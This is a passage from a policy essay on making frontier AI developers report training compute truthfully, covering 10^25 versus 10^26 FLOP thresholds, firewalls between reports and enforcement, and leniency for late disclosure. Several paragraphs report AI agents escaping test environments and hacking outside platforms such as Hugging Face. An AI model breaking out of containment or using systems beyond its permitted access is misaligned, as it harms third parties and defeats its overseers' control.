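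As before, the figures assume that detection always brings the three-month delay, here because officials keep the model off the market while they test it. If they tested it as quickly as an honest developer's model, a developer that expected to pass would have little to fear from detection. With the small fine, it would then report only if the chance of detection were at least about 71%.

Inspections also need to increase gradually with declared compute. If they began only at 10^25 FLOP, a dishonest developer could declare 9×10^24 and escape them, just as Spanish firms reported revenue slightly below €6 million. Inspecting some developers at every declared level, including a few that have declared nothing, would make a small understatement much less useful.

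The capability test is harder to design because it gives developers a new threshold to avoid. A developer could test its model half-heartedly or choose an evaluator known to be lenient. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, shows how difficult the balance is. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

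Such a high standard would bring r close to zero for nearly every developer, which would encourage truthful reporting. The critics Stanciuc quotes object that it would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that, because the bill would not license evaluators, they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Both objections seem right. Candour is less useful to officials if they can hardly ever act on a bad test result. A lower standard with qualified, independent evaluators would make developers somewhat less candid, but their reports would be more useful.

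### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The choice of threshold became more contentious in December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as in California and New York, would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world.

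Anthropic favours 10^25 instead, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained why on the same day, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended the lower figure for large developers. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities may grow faster even if training runs do not.

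He also gave an example of what the higher threshold missed. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold.

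David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would burden firms far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. He argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. In October, Sacks had warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

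At the chip rental prices assumed for the example developer, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17.5 million and one of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.75 billion. If compliance costs $5 million for either run, it adds 29% to the cost of the smaller one and 0.3% to the cost of the larger. As chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold will also reach firms with smaller budgets.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens Sacks's comparison with 10^27 but does not address his point about costs. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though a large company can still afford duties that would strain a start-up. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would help, but a small firm with a dangerous model would escape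 most of the duties. Legislators raised that law's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

Other critics reject compute thresholds altogether. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that legislators have no good way to update one. If they leave it alone, falling prices subject more small firms to it, and if they raise it, they miss small models that have caught up with large ones. He also pointed out that anyone who wants to avoid a published threshold can use it to work out how finely to divide a training run.

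*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the language model developer Cohere, makes a similar case. It warns that developers may work on staying below a threshold instead of reducing risk. One of its examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. The rule of six operations per parameter per token puts Falcon's training compute at about 3.8×10^24 FLOP and Llama's at about 7×10^23, so the better model used roughly a fifth as much.

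These arguments are strong against letting compute alone decide whether to restrict a model, but weaker against using it to decide who sends in a short notice, because a developer has little reason to avoid a duty that takes almost no effort. Cohere itself suggests adding other measures and letting thresholds change over time, as do Heim and Koessler. One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore avoid crossing a loss threshold by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

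A law with several steps could use both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as thresholds. It could require a notice at the lower figure and apply heavier duties at the higher one, or below it if test results gave officials a reason. If a notice cost $50,000 to prepare, it would add about 0.3% to the chip bill for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would answer much of Sacks's objection. Officials would learn about most of the models that Anthropic says a threshold of 10^26 misses. They would still need the power to examine capable models below both thresholds, as the European Commission can.

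### What outsiders did not know

Kaplan said that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high before the disclosure. He gave an upper limit rather than a figure for each model, so the exact errors are unknown. But an estimate of 10^27 FLOP for a model that took less than 10^26 would be too high by a factor of more than ten, and the Californian threshold is only ten times the European one. A regulator could not use such estimates to decide whether a developer had a duty to report.

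The disclosure is limited to most of one company's models in one year. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. Sacks's figure of 10^27 may also be right for some other developer.

Developers usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. A rival that knows both a model's abilities and its training compute can judge how efficient the developer's methods are and whether it could afford to catch up. IT之家 reported that McCandlish acknowledged publishing the information would have some downside for Anthropic, but thought the policy question had become more important. A developer may therefore be reluctant to report its compute even if it doesn't fear restriction. The risk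 that a figure will leak to competitors adds to c, so confidential handling makes truthful reporting less burdensome.

### What the steps cost

A lower threshold covers more developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A notice threshold of 10^24 would cover many more. Reading a few hundred short notices is manageable, given that chemical weapons inspectors deal with thousands of declared sites. Inspections take much more work. If four people spent two weeks on each of 300 models a year, the regulator would need about 50 full-time inspectors. Inspecting only a third of the models, chosen by risk, would reduce that to about 17.

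Epoch AI concludes that any regulation based on training compute must either cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. A rising threshold can give developers a reason to wait. If the threshold were due to double in January, a developer whose run of 1.5×10^25 FLOP exceeded only the current threshold might postpone finishing it from December. Small, frequent increases would reduce the benefit of waiting. A threshold based on the cost of training adjusts automatically as computing becomes cheaper. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million. But a cost threshold gives a developer some room to choose how it values its own chips, and a cheap supplier could help it stay below the limit.

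Each new step also adds a threshold that developers may try to stay under. With the value of compute assumed earlier, a notice that costs $1 million would make it worthwhile to shrink runs up to about 0.2% above its threshold. For an inspection duty that costs $5 million, the figure is about 1.2%. These bands are far narrower than the 26% band created by a single $100 million notch. They are also much smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates, so honest miscounting would probably cause more trouble than deliberate shrinking.

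The most serious weakness is that a developer may not believe a light duty will stay light. This is the ratchet effect again, and recent events in California make the fear reasonable. On 18 November, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state released the recommendations that Governor Newsom had ordered in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They include mandatory standards and independent testing throughout training and deployment, as well as powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

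These are proposals, which the Governor of California justified by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A developer deciding whether to file its first notice will still take the proposals into account. Suppose that filing, or being discovered, puts the example developer on a list, and that it sees a one-in-four chance of a later $200 million restriction on everyone listed. This adds $50 million to the expected cost of reporting. If the developer expects to pass the tests, the detection probability needed to make it report under the small fine rises from 7% to 26%. Inspections provide only 20%, so the developer conceals its run.

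With the $900 million fine, the needed probability rises only from 1% to 6%, and a developer still does better financially by reporting. Legislators who want to rely on smaller penalties could reduce the fear by stating in advance what evidence would justify heavier duties, and by applying them only to training runs that begin after the change. A developer could then report its current run without exposing it to rules that did not exist when it started.

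## Separating reported data from enforcement

A law can encourage truthful reporting by limiting what officials may do with the figures they receive. A firewall is a legal or organisational bar on using reported data for enforcement against whoever reported it. In the example developer's calculation, a firewall lowers r, the probability that a report leads to a restriction.

If the developer trusted a firewall completely, r would fall from 0.5 to zero and the only burden of reporting would be the paperwork. If it thought the firewall had a one-in-five chance of failing, r would be 0.1, and a 10% chance of detection would be enough to make it report even with the $1 million fine. The firewall wouldn't protect a concealed run, so the developer would still face the fine and the delay if the authority detected the run.

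### Choices in designing a firewall

An agency can't act against developers whose names it has never seen, so it matters who holds the reports. Under the revoked American executive order, developers reported to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Reporting to a statistics office or technical institute with no power over them would have reassured developers more. If one agency both collects reports and enforces restrictions, the law can let only named staff see the reports, but developers then have to trust internal rules they can't observe.

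The law also has to define which uses of reported data it bars. Barring only fines would do little for the example developer, which fears a three-month delay, so the law would have to bar restrictions too. Even then, a report might lead officials to a cloud provider whose billing records they could use to justify a restriction without citing the report. A strong firewall therefore also bars evidence derived from the report.

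How long a firewall lasts matters because of the ratchet effect. Suppose it protects only the current run, and officials may use what they learn to set terms that cost the developer $100 million on later runs. The probability of detection would then have to reach about 33% with the small fine and 8% with the large one, even though r for the current run is zero. Deleting the data after a fixed period would protect the developer for longer than a promise not to look at it.

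Finally, most firewalls have exceptions for emergencies or crimes. Each exception raises r again for the developers that expect it to apply to them.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The best-known firewall between reporting and enforcement is in American aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier. Flying's *ASRS* attributes the creation of a national reporting system to this crash and to the industry's lack of a general way to share such warnings.

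The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 but had little success running it alone. The FAA concluded that people would report more if NASA received and analysed the reports. NASA does aviation research but has no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

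The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the protections for people who submit safety reports to NASA. Each report includes a strip identifying the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy, then deletes other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for identities, and a regulation bars the agency from using reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

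A separate protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as air traffic control records. The FAA may still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must be inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Pilots can prove they reported by showing the strip NASA returns to them. This protection resembles leniency for a confessed breach, although NASA never passes the pilot's report to the FAA.

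Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to send it reports of either, and forwards any it receives to the responsible agencies with the names attached. It also passes on urgent safety warnings after removing identifying details.

The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod, an average of about 30,000 a year over its 50 years. The contrast with the FAA's own attempt suggests that an independent recipient mattered, but the penalty waiver also gives pilots a strong reason to file when they know a controller saw their mistake. The total doesn't show how many mistakes go unreported.

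A compute authority could have reports sent to a separate recipient and bar the use of evidence derived from them, but anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can discard names because a hazard report is useful regardless of who filed it. A compute authority usually needs to know which developer trained the model, and there are so few large developers that the size and date of a run might identify its owner even without a name. The aviation waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, while a developer plans a run of 2×10^25 FLOP months in advance.

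### Protection for companies that report cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 makes reporting compulsory but separates the reported data from enforcement. The Act requires covered companies, in sectors such as energy and health care, to report a substantial cyberattack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which mainly helps organisations defend their systems.

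Federal, state and local authorities may not use information obtained solely through a report to CISA to regulate the company, including through enforcement, but they may act on evidence from other sources. They may also use reports to develop general cybersecurity rules, so a company's disclosures can still contribute to stricter regulation later. If a regulator accepts the CISA report in place of one it requires itself, it can use that report for enforcement.

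The Act also exempts reports from public-records requests and keeps them out of evidence in court. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena, and it can pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators. A company that reports on time therefore gets protection that it would lose by waiting for the subpoena. An equivalent rule for compute reporting would protect figures that a developer files on time but not those that officials later have to compel.

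This law provides little evidence of how companies respond, because most of its duties depended on a rule that CISA was still writing in 2025. A 2015 law protects companies that share technical warnings about cyber threats. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, but it included a clause that kept protecting information companies had shared before it expired. A compute law needs a similar clause, since a developer can't take back a figure after filing it.

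### Tax records and immigration enforcement

American tax law limits who can see tax returns, but officials widened access long after people had come to rely on those limits. Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after the Watergate scandal, to make tax returns confidential except where the code allows disclosure. In a court brief published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, 115 members of Congress argue that the section was meant to promote voluntary compliance as well as privacy.

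The protection mattered especially to immigrants without legal status, who owe tax on their earnings and often file with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged them to file. According to Brookings, it told the Washington Post in 2017 that section 6103 did not authorise it to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

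In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with ICE. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289. Congress had not changed the law; the government relied on an existing exception for non-tax criminal investigations, which gives names and addresses less protection than other tax information.

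In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement, because the exception allows the IRS to disclose an address in answer to a proper request. In September the court upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had used to carry it out. The law requires ICE to supply the taxpayer's address, but the IRS had not required it to do so. The law also limits disclosure to staff "personally and directly engaged" in a case, yet one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses.

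The checks on ICE's requests had been weak. One judge, quoted by Thomson Reuters, noted that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" as an address and still received a real one. TaxProf Blog (2026) reported that a Treasury inspector general found that the IRS had not matched records accurately and that ICE had not met safeguarding standards before it signed the agreement.

A separate court in Massachusetts has barred ICE from using the addresses it already holds. The judge found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations apart from civil enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters. The government has appealed. At the October hearing, appeal judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

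These rulings have limited further sharing, but ICE received the addresses in summer 2025, before the first order that November. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the September judgment on the "steep civil and criminal consequences" officials face for wilful unlawful disclosure. Those penalties already existed in 2025 but did not prevent the transfer. According to Brookings, ICE has said it has not used the data to deport anyone.

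Tax preparers report that fewer immigrants are filing. Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026) describes a Massachusetts non-profit where filings by ITIN holders fell by 25% in 2025, to just over 100, and applications for new ITINs fell to 35, a quarter of the previous year's total. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026) reports that about 550 regular clients of a larger firm in Maryland, or 15% of the total, did not return in 2026.

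Data sharing is only one possible cause. Some of the Maryland clients had left the country or been deported, and Congress had restricted a child tax credit that gave many families a reason to file. Reader Supported News' *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes* notes that no official data exist on the revenue effect. The figure in its title is the top of the Yale Budget Lab's projected range and includes losses from deportation and lower migration. The evidence supports a loss of trust among some filers, but not an estimate of how much the agreement reduced filing.

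The Massachusetts non-profit's waiting list shrank as soon as President Trump returned to office, before the IRS had agreed to share any data, so people were evidently responding to what they expected officials to do. Changing what a form asks can add to such fears. In October the administration proposed that taxpayers state their citizenship on the main tax form, according to Associated Press' *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* (2026). A developer would similarly have to consider what a compute form might ask in the future and how the law protecting its answers might be interpreted.

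NASA cannot reveal which pilot filed a safety report once it has returned the report's identification strip, whereas the IRS keeps names and addresses because it needs them to collect tax. A compute authority would be closer to the IRS, but it could still delete detailed logs after checking a total and keep only the developer's name, the total and the date.

### Confidentiality in the AI laws

The EU AI Act protects reported information from publication more than from use in enforcement. Article 78 requires officials to respect trade secrets, secure the data and request only what they strictly need. But the European Commission both receives notifications and enforces the duties, so it can use a developer's notification as the starting point for an evaluation, a restriction or a fine. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so competitors can learn that a model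 is listed, though not its exact compute.

The Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. A Chinese developer that trained its model on American chips abroad therefore can't rule out that the compute figure it reports will reach the US government.

Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. This separation offers developers limited protection, because the law lets agencies share reports and does not bar the attorney general from using them as evidence. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised incident summaries, but the law covers so few developers that readers may guess which one a summary describes. The state does not collect compute totals, so these rules would affect compute reporting only if a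 later law required developers to submit those totals.

| Scheme | Who receives reports | Main protection | What officials may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation safety reports | NASA | The FAA cannot use a report, or evidence derived from it, in enforcement | Act on accidents, crimes and evidence from other sources |
| US cyber-incident law | CISA | Authorities cannot regulate a company using information obtained solely from its report | Act on other evidence or on answers to a subpoena |
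| US tax code, section 6103 | IRS | Secrecy outside the tax agency | Enforce tax law and share data under listed exceptions |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Secrecy for trade secrets and other confidential data | Use a notification to evaluate, restrict or fine |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Exemption from public-records requests | Share reports with other agencies and use them in a lawsuit |

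Confidentiality reduces c, but neither AI law does much to reduce r. The European law's large fine can make up for this. Under California's law, developers have little to fear from a report now, but they would lack protection if the state later added restrictions.

### Whether developers would believe the promise

The US government tested developers' trust in June 2026. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order creating a framework under which developers can voluntarily give officials access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or permits.

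Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not check the nationality of its users at scale, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited national security authorities.

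Anthropic thought the order might reflect a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute (Defensemirror.com, *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). About two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence (Tech Policy Press). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

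No compute report triggered this order, but it matters to developers who will report compute in the future because the promise not to create a licensing system did not limit the government's other powers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law. The Center for American Progress argues that it turned the framework into a de facto licensing system. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that in late July, developers still did not know exactly how the review would work or whether it was truly voluntary.

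A firewall in a compute-reporting law would have the same weakness if it restrained only the officials acting under that law. To be credible, it would have to cover export controls and other national security powers, and let developers challenge a breach in court quickly, because a ruling a year later couldn't give the example developer back its three months. Officials may resist such limits because they most want freedom to act in national security cases.

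The withdrawal affects reporting less than the shock of it might suggest. If officials would restrict a model anyway, for example because of tests after its release, the developer faces the loss from that restriction whether it reports its compute or conceals it. The loss discourages reporting only if the developer thinks its report would make a restriction more likely or bring it forward. Early contact with officials might help a developer correct a misunderstanding before release.

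Possible European investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI are more closely connected to disclosure, because both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports". Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act.

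These investigations did not arise from compute reports either. A developer could still conclude that disclosing a problem invites an investigation, particularly if a rival stayed silent about a similar problem. But the hacked organisations might have exposed the incidents anyway, so silence might have gained the companies little. The incidents also affected outsiders, so a firewall modelled on aviation's, which excludes accidents, might not have covered them. How the Commission treats the two companies' disclosures will therefore matter more to companies deciding whether to report in future than its decision to investigate. If it gives the two companies credit for disclosing, disclosure may still look better than silence.

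### The case against a firewall

The main objection to a strong firewall is that it stops officials from acting on dangers they learn about from reports. Suppose a developer reports a training run along with test results showing that the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Under a complete firewall, officials would know of the danger but could not delay the release. If an attack followed, the public could reasonably blame both the officials and the legislators who had barred them from acting.

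A complete firewall would also defeat the purpose of a threshold meant to pick out models for closer examination. Officials could use developers' filings as statistics, but not as grounds for examining or restricting a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends incident reporting partly because existing regulators could then address the risks it uncovers. The US Department of Homeland Security makes a broader version of this argument about tax data. A spokesperson told Axios that government agencies should share information with each other "to solve problems".

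The aviation example only partly answers the objection. The FAA can ignore the identity of a pilot who reports an altitude error because it has its own inspectors, licences and radar records, and because such an error rarely threatens anyone after the flight has landed. A compute authority may have no source of information besides the reports, and a reported model may remain dangerous for years.

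A bar on derived evidence would also let a developer report everything that might incriminate it and later argue that any evidence against it came from the report. American prosecutors have faced this problem with witnesses who testify under immunity. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his protected testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors had taken precautions but could not prove that every witness's evidence was independent of that testimony.

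A rule against using reported data for enforcement could make an exception for dangerous models as a compromise, but this would restore the incentive to underreport for the developers that matter most. Like restrictions based on capability tests, the exception would need strong penalties for underreporting or good ways to detect it.

### Partial firewalls

Reporting only the total compute used for each run would protect developers' methods, because officials would not see code, data or test results. A leak would therefore do less commercial damage. This would reduce r only if the law also limited what officials could request next, because officials who receive a high total can usually ask for the test results. Combining all developers' totals would give more protection, but officials would learn only how much training the industry does. A combined figure could still expose individual firms.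 If two developers reported a joint total of 5×10^25 FLOP, the one that used 2×10^25 could work out the other's figure by subtraction.

Requiring independent evidence is more promising. Officials would receive the full report but could restrict a model only if another source, such as cloud records, gave them sufficient grounds. Suppose they would find such evidence 20% of the time whether or not the example developer reported. Reporting would then cost an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $20 million. With the $1 million fine, concealing would cost about $40 million, because discovery would bring the fine and make the delay certain. Reporting is therefore cheaper even at a 20% detection rate, far below the 50% needed without a firewall.

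This works because the same evidence would expose a developer whether or not it reported, but the developer is treated better if it did. It stops working if the report helps officials find the evidence. If filing raised their chance of finding it from 20% to 60%, the expected cost of reporting would be $60 million and the developer would conceal. For a developer with a dangerous model and an r of 0.9, a rise from 20% to 23% would be enough to make it conceal. Officials could reduce this problem by recording what other evidence they hold before opening a report, which would also help them prove in court that the evidence didn't come from the report.

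The next table applies the rule to ten developers with dangerous models, each with an r of 0.9. The chance of independent detection is 20%, and reports do not help officials find evidence.

| Fine | Rule | Developers that report | Models officials know about | Models they can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No firewall | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $1 million | Independent evidence required | 10 | 10 | About 2 |
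| $900 million | No firewall | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| $900 million | Independent evidence required | 10 | 10 | About 2 |

With the small fine, the firewall prevents almost no restrictions, because the developers would not have reported without it. Officials learn about eight more models and can warn possible targets, prepare defences or ask the developers for voluntary precautions. With the large fine, the developers would report anyway, so the firewall prevents about seven restrictions and brings in no extra reports. An independent-evidence rule therefore suits a law with low penalties, such as California's, better than it suits the AI Act.

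The example assumes that developers trust the firewall and that officials keep to it even when they know of eight dangerous models they cannot restrict. Officials would be strongly tempted to make an exception. A legislature could define one in advance for an imminent threat to life, require a judge to approve each use, and publish how often officials invoke it. Developers with the most dangerous models would still have a reason to conceal them, but the others could estimate r from the published record.

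## Leniency for those who come forward

A developer that has already missed a report may want to correct it but fear the fine and the restriction that could follow. Under a safe harbour, developers that meet stated conditions, such as prompt disclosure, face a reduced penalty or none. The terms have to be generous enough that developers are better off confessing than staying silent, but not so generous that they stop reporting on time.

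### What a confession should cost

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the standard economic argument for offering leniency to people who confess. In its model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines each person with probability p. A guilty person who is examined pays a fine F, so the expected fine for staying silent is p × F. If the authority offers a reduced fine equal to that amount, or slightly below it, guilty people confess. Anyone still deciding whether to commit the act faces almost the same expected penalty as before, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

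With p = 0.1 and F = $900 million, staying silent costs a firm $90 million on average, so the authority should offer a fine just under that. Firms that care only about the average outcome would not confess if the offer were $100 million. They would confess if the fine were waived completely, but a full waiver would also remove their reason to obey the law in the first place.

The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate firms that confess. Suppose it oversees 100 firms, 40 of which have hidden a training run, and each investigation costs $2 million. Investigating a tenth of all firms costs $20 million. If the 40 confess, the authority can investigate a tenth of the other 60 for $12 million and keep p the same. The saving is larger if officials know that someone trained an unreported model but not who, because a confession then ends the search. Firms that dislike risk also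 benefit from exchanging a small chance of a very large fine for a known payment.

Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people stay silent in practice. The discount is often too small, some people underestimate the risk or don't know they broke a rule, and others know they are unusually hard to catch. The last group is a problem for compute reporting. A developer that trained its model in an uncooperative country might put p at 2%, which makes the expected fine only $18 million. It would reject a reduced fine of $89 million that a developer with an ordinary cloud account would accept.

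### When a confession also brings a restriction

The calculation so far includes only fines, but the example developer also fears the $200 million delay. Suppose it hid its run when it thought p was 5%. Silence then had an expected cost of $55 million, compared with $100 million for reporting on time. Cloud providers have since begun to share records, raising p to 10% and the expected cost of silence to 0.1 × ($900 million + $200 million), or $110 million. If a confession is certain to bring the delay, it costs $200 million even with no fine, so leniency on the fine alone doesn't give the developer enough reason to come forward.

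The authority has to make the restriction less likely, shorter or conditional on further evidence. It also has to keep the total cost of confessing above $100 million, or developers will have no reason to report on time. In the table, the cost of a delay is assumed to be proportional to its length.

| Terms after a confession | Expected cost of confessing | Cheaper than silence ($110 million)? | Costlier than reporting on time ($100 million)? |
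|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, certain three-month delay | $200 million | No | Yes |
| No fine, certain seven-week delay | $108 million | Yes | Yes |
| No fine, 50% chance of a three-month delay | $100 million | Yes | No |
| $5 million fine, 50% chance of a three-month delay | $105 million | Yes | Yes |
| $20 million fine, 50% chance of a three-month delay | $120 million | No | Yes |

Under the simplest workable terms, the authority treats a late report like a timely one and adds a small fine. The fine must be between zero and $10 million, which leaves the authority little room for error. If p rose to 15%, silence would cost $165 million and the fine could be as high as $65 million.

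Leniency can't make up for a weak penalty. With a maximum fine of $1 million and p at 10%, staying silent costs the developer only about $20 million in expectation. To persuade the developer to confess, an offer would have to make confessing cost less than that, which would also make it far cheaper than reporting on time.

The authority has more room to fine late reports if the restriction depends on tests. For a developer that sees a 10% chance of failing them, the expected delay costs $20 million whether it reports on time or confesses. The authority could then charge up to $90 million for a late report, the same as with fines alone. But a developer that sees a 90% chance of failing would expect to lose $180 million by confessing, so it would stay silent even if the authority waived the fine.

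### Environmental violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency under its Audit Policy since 1995. A company that finds a violation through systematic internal checks and meets the other conditions does not pay the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. If it finds the violation by other means, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The EPA can still charge the company for any money it saved by breaking the rule.

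Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, report that industry asked for more because the policy kept that charge, left companies unsure whether they might face criminal prosecution, and required them to take whatever steps the agency thought necessary to prevent a recurrence. They also examined the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 and found that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Companies seem to have used the policy mainly to settle minor matters. A missed compute report is formally a paperwork violation too, but a developer that hides a dangerous model is more like a factory that hides a toxic leak.

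In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators treated self-reports as a sign that a company was policing itself effectively, and shifted enforcement away from companies that reported. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing then improved their compliance and environmental performance, which Toffel and Short take as evidence that the companies deserved the lighter treatment.

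In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects at facilities with clean records but none at facilities with a history of problems. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so those that did may already have been planning to improve. An AI regulator could reasonably inspect a developer with an otherwise good record less often after it confesses, but a confession from a developer with several past violations would be a poor reason to reduce inspections.

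### Offshore accounts and the option to confess later

In March 2009 the IRS opened a seven-month programme for American taxpayers who had hidden money abroad. Participants paid the tax they owed with interest, a penalty of up to 25% of that tax, and a second penalty of 20% of the value of their offshore assets. Outside the programme, the civil penalty for an undeclared account could reach half its balance, and prison was possible. About 15,000 people came forward. The median participant had about $569,000 offshore and paid a penalty of about $108,000. A second programme in 2011 attracted about 18,000 people, and in 2012 the IRS opened one with no closing date. Dominika Langenmayr's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) cites an IRS estimate that its offshore programmes had raised $8 billion.

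These figures show that many people will confess on suitable terms, but not how many others hid money because they expected to confess later. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017) studies this effect. It starts from the observation that a rational evader confesses only after learning something new, because otherwise the calculation that led to the evasion would still apply.

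In Germany, for example, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid an informant €2.5 million in February 2010 for the names and balances of German account holders in Switzerland. By Langenmayr's count, Germans made 28,329 voluntary disclosures that year, about 18,100 more than the average for the previous four years. Governments may respond to similar pressure, as South Korea did when it disclosed past nuclear experiments in 2004, soon after accepting wider inspections.

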